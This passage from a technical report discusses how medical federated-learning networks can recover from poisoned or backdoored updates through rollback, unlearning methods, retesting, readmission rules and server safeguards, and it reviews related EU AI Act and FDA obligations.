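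*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) describes Crab, a method that chooses the rollback point by calculation. It estimates how strongly the malicious nodes had influenced the model by round $j$, written $S(j)$, and goes back to the latest round at which this stays within a set limit $\Phi(j)$:

$$j^* = \max\{\, j : S(j) \le \Phi(j)\,\}$$

This saves training, but by design it leaves a little poison in the model. For a backdoor, which may need only a small change to the model, a firm date is safer than a threshold.

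The federation can't recover the model by deleting the bad hospital's updates and adding up the rest, because the honest hospitals computed their later updates from a poisoned model. In the five-hospital example, the parameter started at 0.50 and the honest updates averaged 0.1025. Suppose the honest hospitals' data fit best at 0.705 and their updates move the parameter halfway there, on average. After the attack the parameter stands at 0.282, so their next updates average 0.2115. Adding the honest averages gives 0.50 + 0.1025 + 0.2115 = 0.814, but without the attack the parameter would have reached 0.654. The sum is too high because the second honest update partly corrected for the attack, which the deletion had already removed.

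### Removing one node's influence without full retraining

Federated unlearning tries to produce the model that the other nodes would have trained on their own, using a fraction of the computation needed to retrain it. Much of the research concerns privacy, such as when a patient withdraws consent or a hospital leaves. Recovery from an attack is harder because the node being removed may be hostile. *FedUP* (2025), which prunes selected connections in the poisoned network, assumes that malicious nodes can't be relied on to help remove their own influence.

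*FedRecover* (2022) was an early method designed for recovering from poisoning. The server stores every round's model and updates, then repeats the training without the compromised nodes. It estimates most of the honest updates from the stored history, so the hospitals avoid most of the computation.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, start from the poisoned model instead. Their method, FAUN, averages each compromised node's last ten updates and adjusts the average to do as much harm as possible on a small clean dataset. For ten rounds, the server uses the adjusted average to cancel the node's influence while the honest nodes train. Ordinary training then continues for another 40 rounds.

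They tested recovery on handwritten digits with 20 nodes, six of them malicious. Before recovery, the backdoor worked on 99.8% of triggered images.

| Method | Time | Attack success rate afterwards | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 406 s | 0.3% | 97.8% |
| FAUN | 124 s | 0.5% | 97.3% |
| Crab | 338 s | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| FedEraser, which corrects stored updates | 490 s | 1.1% | 91.8% |
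| FedRecover | 744 s | 0.5% | 90.4% |

Two of the four unlearning methods took longer than retraining. FAUN was faster because it ran 50 rounds while retraining ran 200. At the same speed per round, 50 rounds of retraining would take about 102 seconds, so FAUN saves time only if retraining needs many more rounds than that. The published formula moves the model towards the point where the error on the clean data is highest, which would repeat the harmful step instead of reversing it. This may be a sign error, but a federation should check the code before using the method.

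A much faster method left most of a backdoor in place. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, 2026) estimated how the model would change if one node's data were removed, then applied that change directly. They tested the method on everyday photographs, with one malicious node out of ten.

| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
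| Poisoned | 84.4% | 72.7% | – |
| After unlearning | 71.4% | 72.6% | 4 seconds |
| After retraining | 9.6% | 72.6% | 31 minutes |

An ordinary accuracy check would not distinguish these three models. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend the method as a first response, with retraining to follow. However, the node that holds the unwanted data has to calculate the correction, so a hacked hospital could send a false one.

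*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) provides the broadest medical evidence, comparing 12 unlearning methods on tasks that include classifying, outlining and denoising medical images. On four sets of small images, most methods ran 15 to 107 times faster than retraining, but FedEraser took about as long as retraining or longer. On lymph-node slides from five hospitals, several methods matched the retrained model's accuracy of about 69% at the remaining hospitals. The simplest method, which trains the model to do badly on the departing hospital's data, reduced accuracy to 50%.

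Chen and Shu also planted a backdoor in a model for blood-cell images and found that it did not return after unlearning, even with three more passes of training. This is encouraging, but most of their tests removed an ordinary node, and many of those removals barely changed the model's performance. They advise estimating how hard a removal will be and retraining fully for difficult cases, such as removing a hospital that is the only source of data on one diagnosis.

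A successful backdoor test may overstate how much of a compromised node's influence an unlearning method has removed. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that backdoored records usually contradict the other nodes' data, so further training on that data tends to erase the backdoor. The same training may leave the compromised node's other influence untouched, including the effect of slightly wrong labels that don't obviously contradict the other data.

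When only a few hospitals take part, the time saved by unlearning rarely justifies these risks. *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning with Invariance Calibration for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports unlearning in 295 seconds on the OASIS dataset, 18 times faster than retraining. That implies retraining took about an hour and a half, and hospitals with a sound fallback model can wait that long. Unlearning is more attractive for thousands of home monitors, which may take weeks to come back online for a new training run. But most of these methods need individual updates from the server's records, so they can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

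### Retesting, reviewing patients and readmission

Each hospital should test the recovered model on its own patients against performance limits set before the incident. Finding a backdoor is harder, because a test with the wrong trigger will miss it. Investigators may find the trigger in the preserved records, for example if every mislabelled scan has the same mark in a corner. If they don't, proof that the compromised node contributed nothing to the recovered model is better evidence that the backdoor is gone than any test with guessed triggers.

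Removing a hospital can also cause the model to lose abilities that depended on that hospital's data. If the hospital supplied all the examples of one rare tumour, the recovered model won't recognise that tumour, and the other hospitals need to know this before they use the model.

Patients may already have received results from a suspect model. Suppose three hospitals each used the round-60 model on 40 scans a day for 60 days, a total of 7,200 scans. The hospitals could run the last sound model on all of these scans and have specialists start their review with those on which the two models disagree.

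Before readmission, the hospital should find the cause, rebuild the machine and get new keys. It must also correct its records, or it will train on the same poisoned data again. For the first ten rounds or so, the server could test the hospital's updates without adding them to the model. A hospital that mixed up its glucose units might return within days, while one where an insider changed labels for a year may have to recheck thousands of diagnoses.

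### Hospitals that drop out, and a server that fails

Suspending a hospital also reduces protection against the next attack. Krum needs seven hospitals to withstand two bad nodes. A federation of eight can suspend one and keep that guarantee, but if another loses its connection, the remaining six can withstand only one. The server should pause training when too few hospitals are online for the chosen aggregation rule.

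If the central server breaks down, training stops, but every hospital can keep using its approved model. A standby server with copies of the stored models and records can take over later. An intruder who controls the server is more dangerous, because they can bypass robust aggregation and send out any model. The intruder could also send one hospital a different model from the one the others receive, but the hospitals can detect this by comparing hashes.

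Before a new model enters clinical use, a named person at each hospital should approve a fixed version after local tests, and the release should require a signature from a key that is never on the training server. To release a poisoned model, an intruder would then have to compromise two separate systems and get the model past the local tests.

Each hospital also needs a fallback model. The previous approved version is the obvious choice if it predates the compromise. A model trained only on the hospital's own records is safer because no other site could have influenced it, but its quality varies. Local models did almost as well as the federated one in the HIV study, but much worse in EXAM, the COVID-19 federation. A hospital should measure the difference between its local model and the federated one in advance, and keep the fallback up to date.

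### Federations without a central server

In a server-free federation, hospitals exchange models directly with their neighbours, and each does its own averaging. No single machine can stop training or send a poisoned model to everyone, but each hospital sees only a few updates, which weakens its defence. If each of eight equal hospitals has four neighbours, a compromised one supplies one of the five models that each neighbour averages, a share of 20% compared with 12.5% under a central server. Nobody can suspend it for the whole group, so each neighbour has to cut it off separately.

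A blockchain makes it hard for an intruder to delete evidence, and software on it can enforce the rules for joining. But it still accepts a poisoned update from a valid member, as FedSecure-Chain does. Bhardwaj and Sumangali list model poisoning among the remaining risks, along with Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins under many false identities. They also warn of delays and poor scaling in blockchains that use proof of work, in which computers compete to solve puzzles.

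Wynn, Mollajafari and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain-Based AI Intelligent Systems in Healthcare*, tested a system that excluded poisoning nodes and blocked false identities. They acknowledge that a blockchain alone can't detect changing threats. In one test, a defence raised the F1 score from 0.776 under attack to 0.912. The improvement came from a filter that tracks each node's past scores, which an ordinary server could also run. They used about 570 breast tumour records and ran the blockchain on a single computer, so its delays of 19 to 39 milliseconds don't reliably indicate the delays in a network of hospitals.

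Hospitals that already know one another may not need a blockchain, because a signed log with a copy at every site would preserve the same evidence. Either kind of log should hold hashes of the updates, not the updates themselves, since nobody can delete patient information from a permanent record.

### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter how they work. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve "data poisoning" (manipulated training data) and "model poisoning" (manipulated pre-trained components). A backdoor in the starting model counts as model poisoning, while a hospital's altered update fits more naturally under the general duty to withstand unauthorised changes.

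These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm CMS gives the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, as 2 August 2028. A grace period covers some systems on the market by then, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

The duties could change again before that date. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices in Europe, says the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to devices. But the amended Act lets the European Commission limit specific requirements where product law gives equivalent protection. The Commission also proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the device law reform on 3 December 2026.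 TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market such a device must include a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after the sale. It must also provide security updates and list the device's software components. That list would help a federation find every site that runs a compromised component.

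The FDA also lets manufacturers seek approval for future changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. A manufacturer could include retraining without a suspended hospital and the tests the new model must pass. If the plan covers only retraining with additional data, a model that leaves out a hospital may need a new submission, and clinics would have to use the fallback until the FDA decides.
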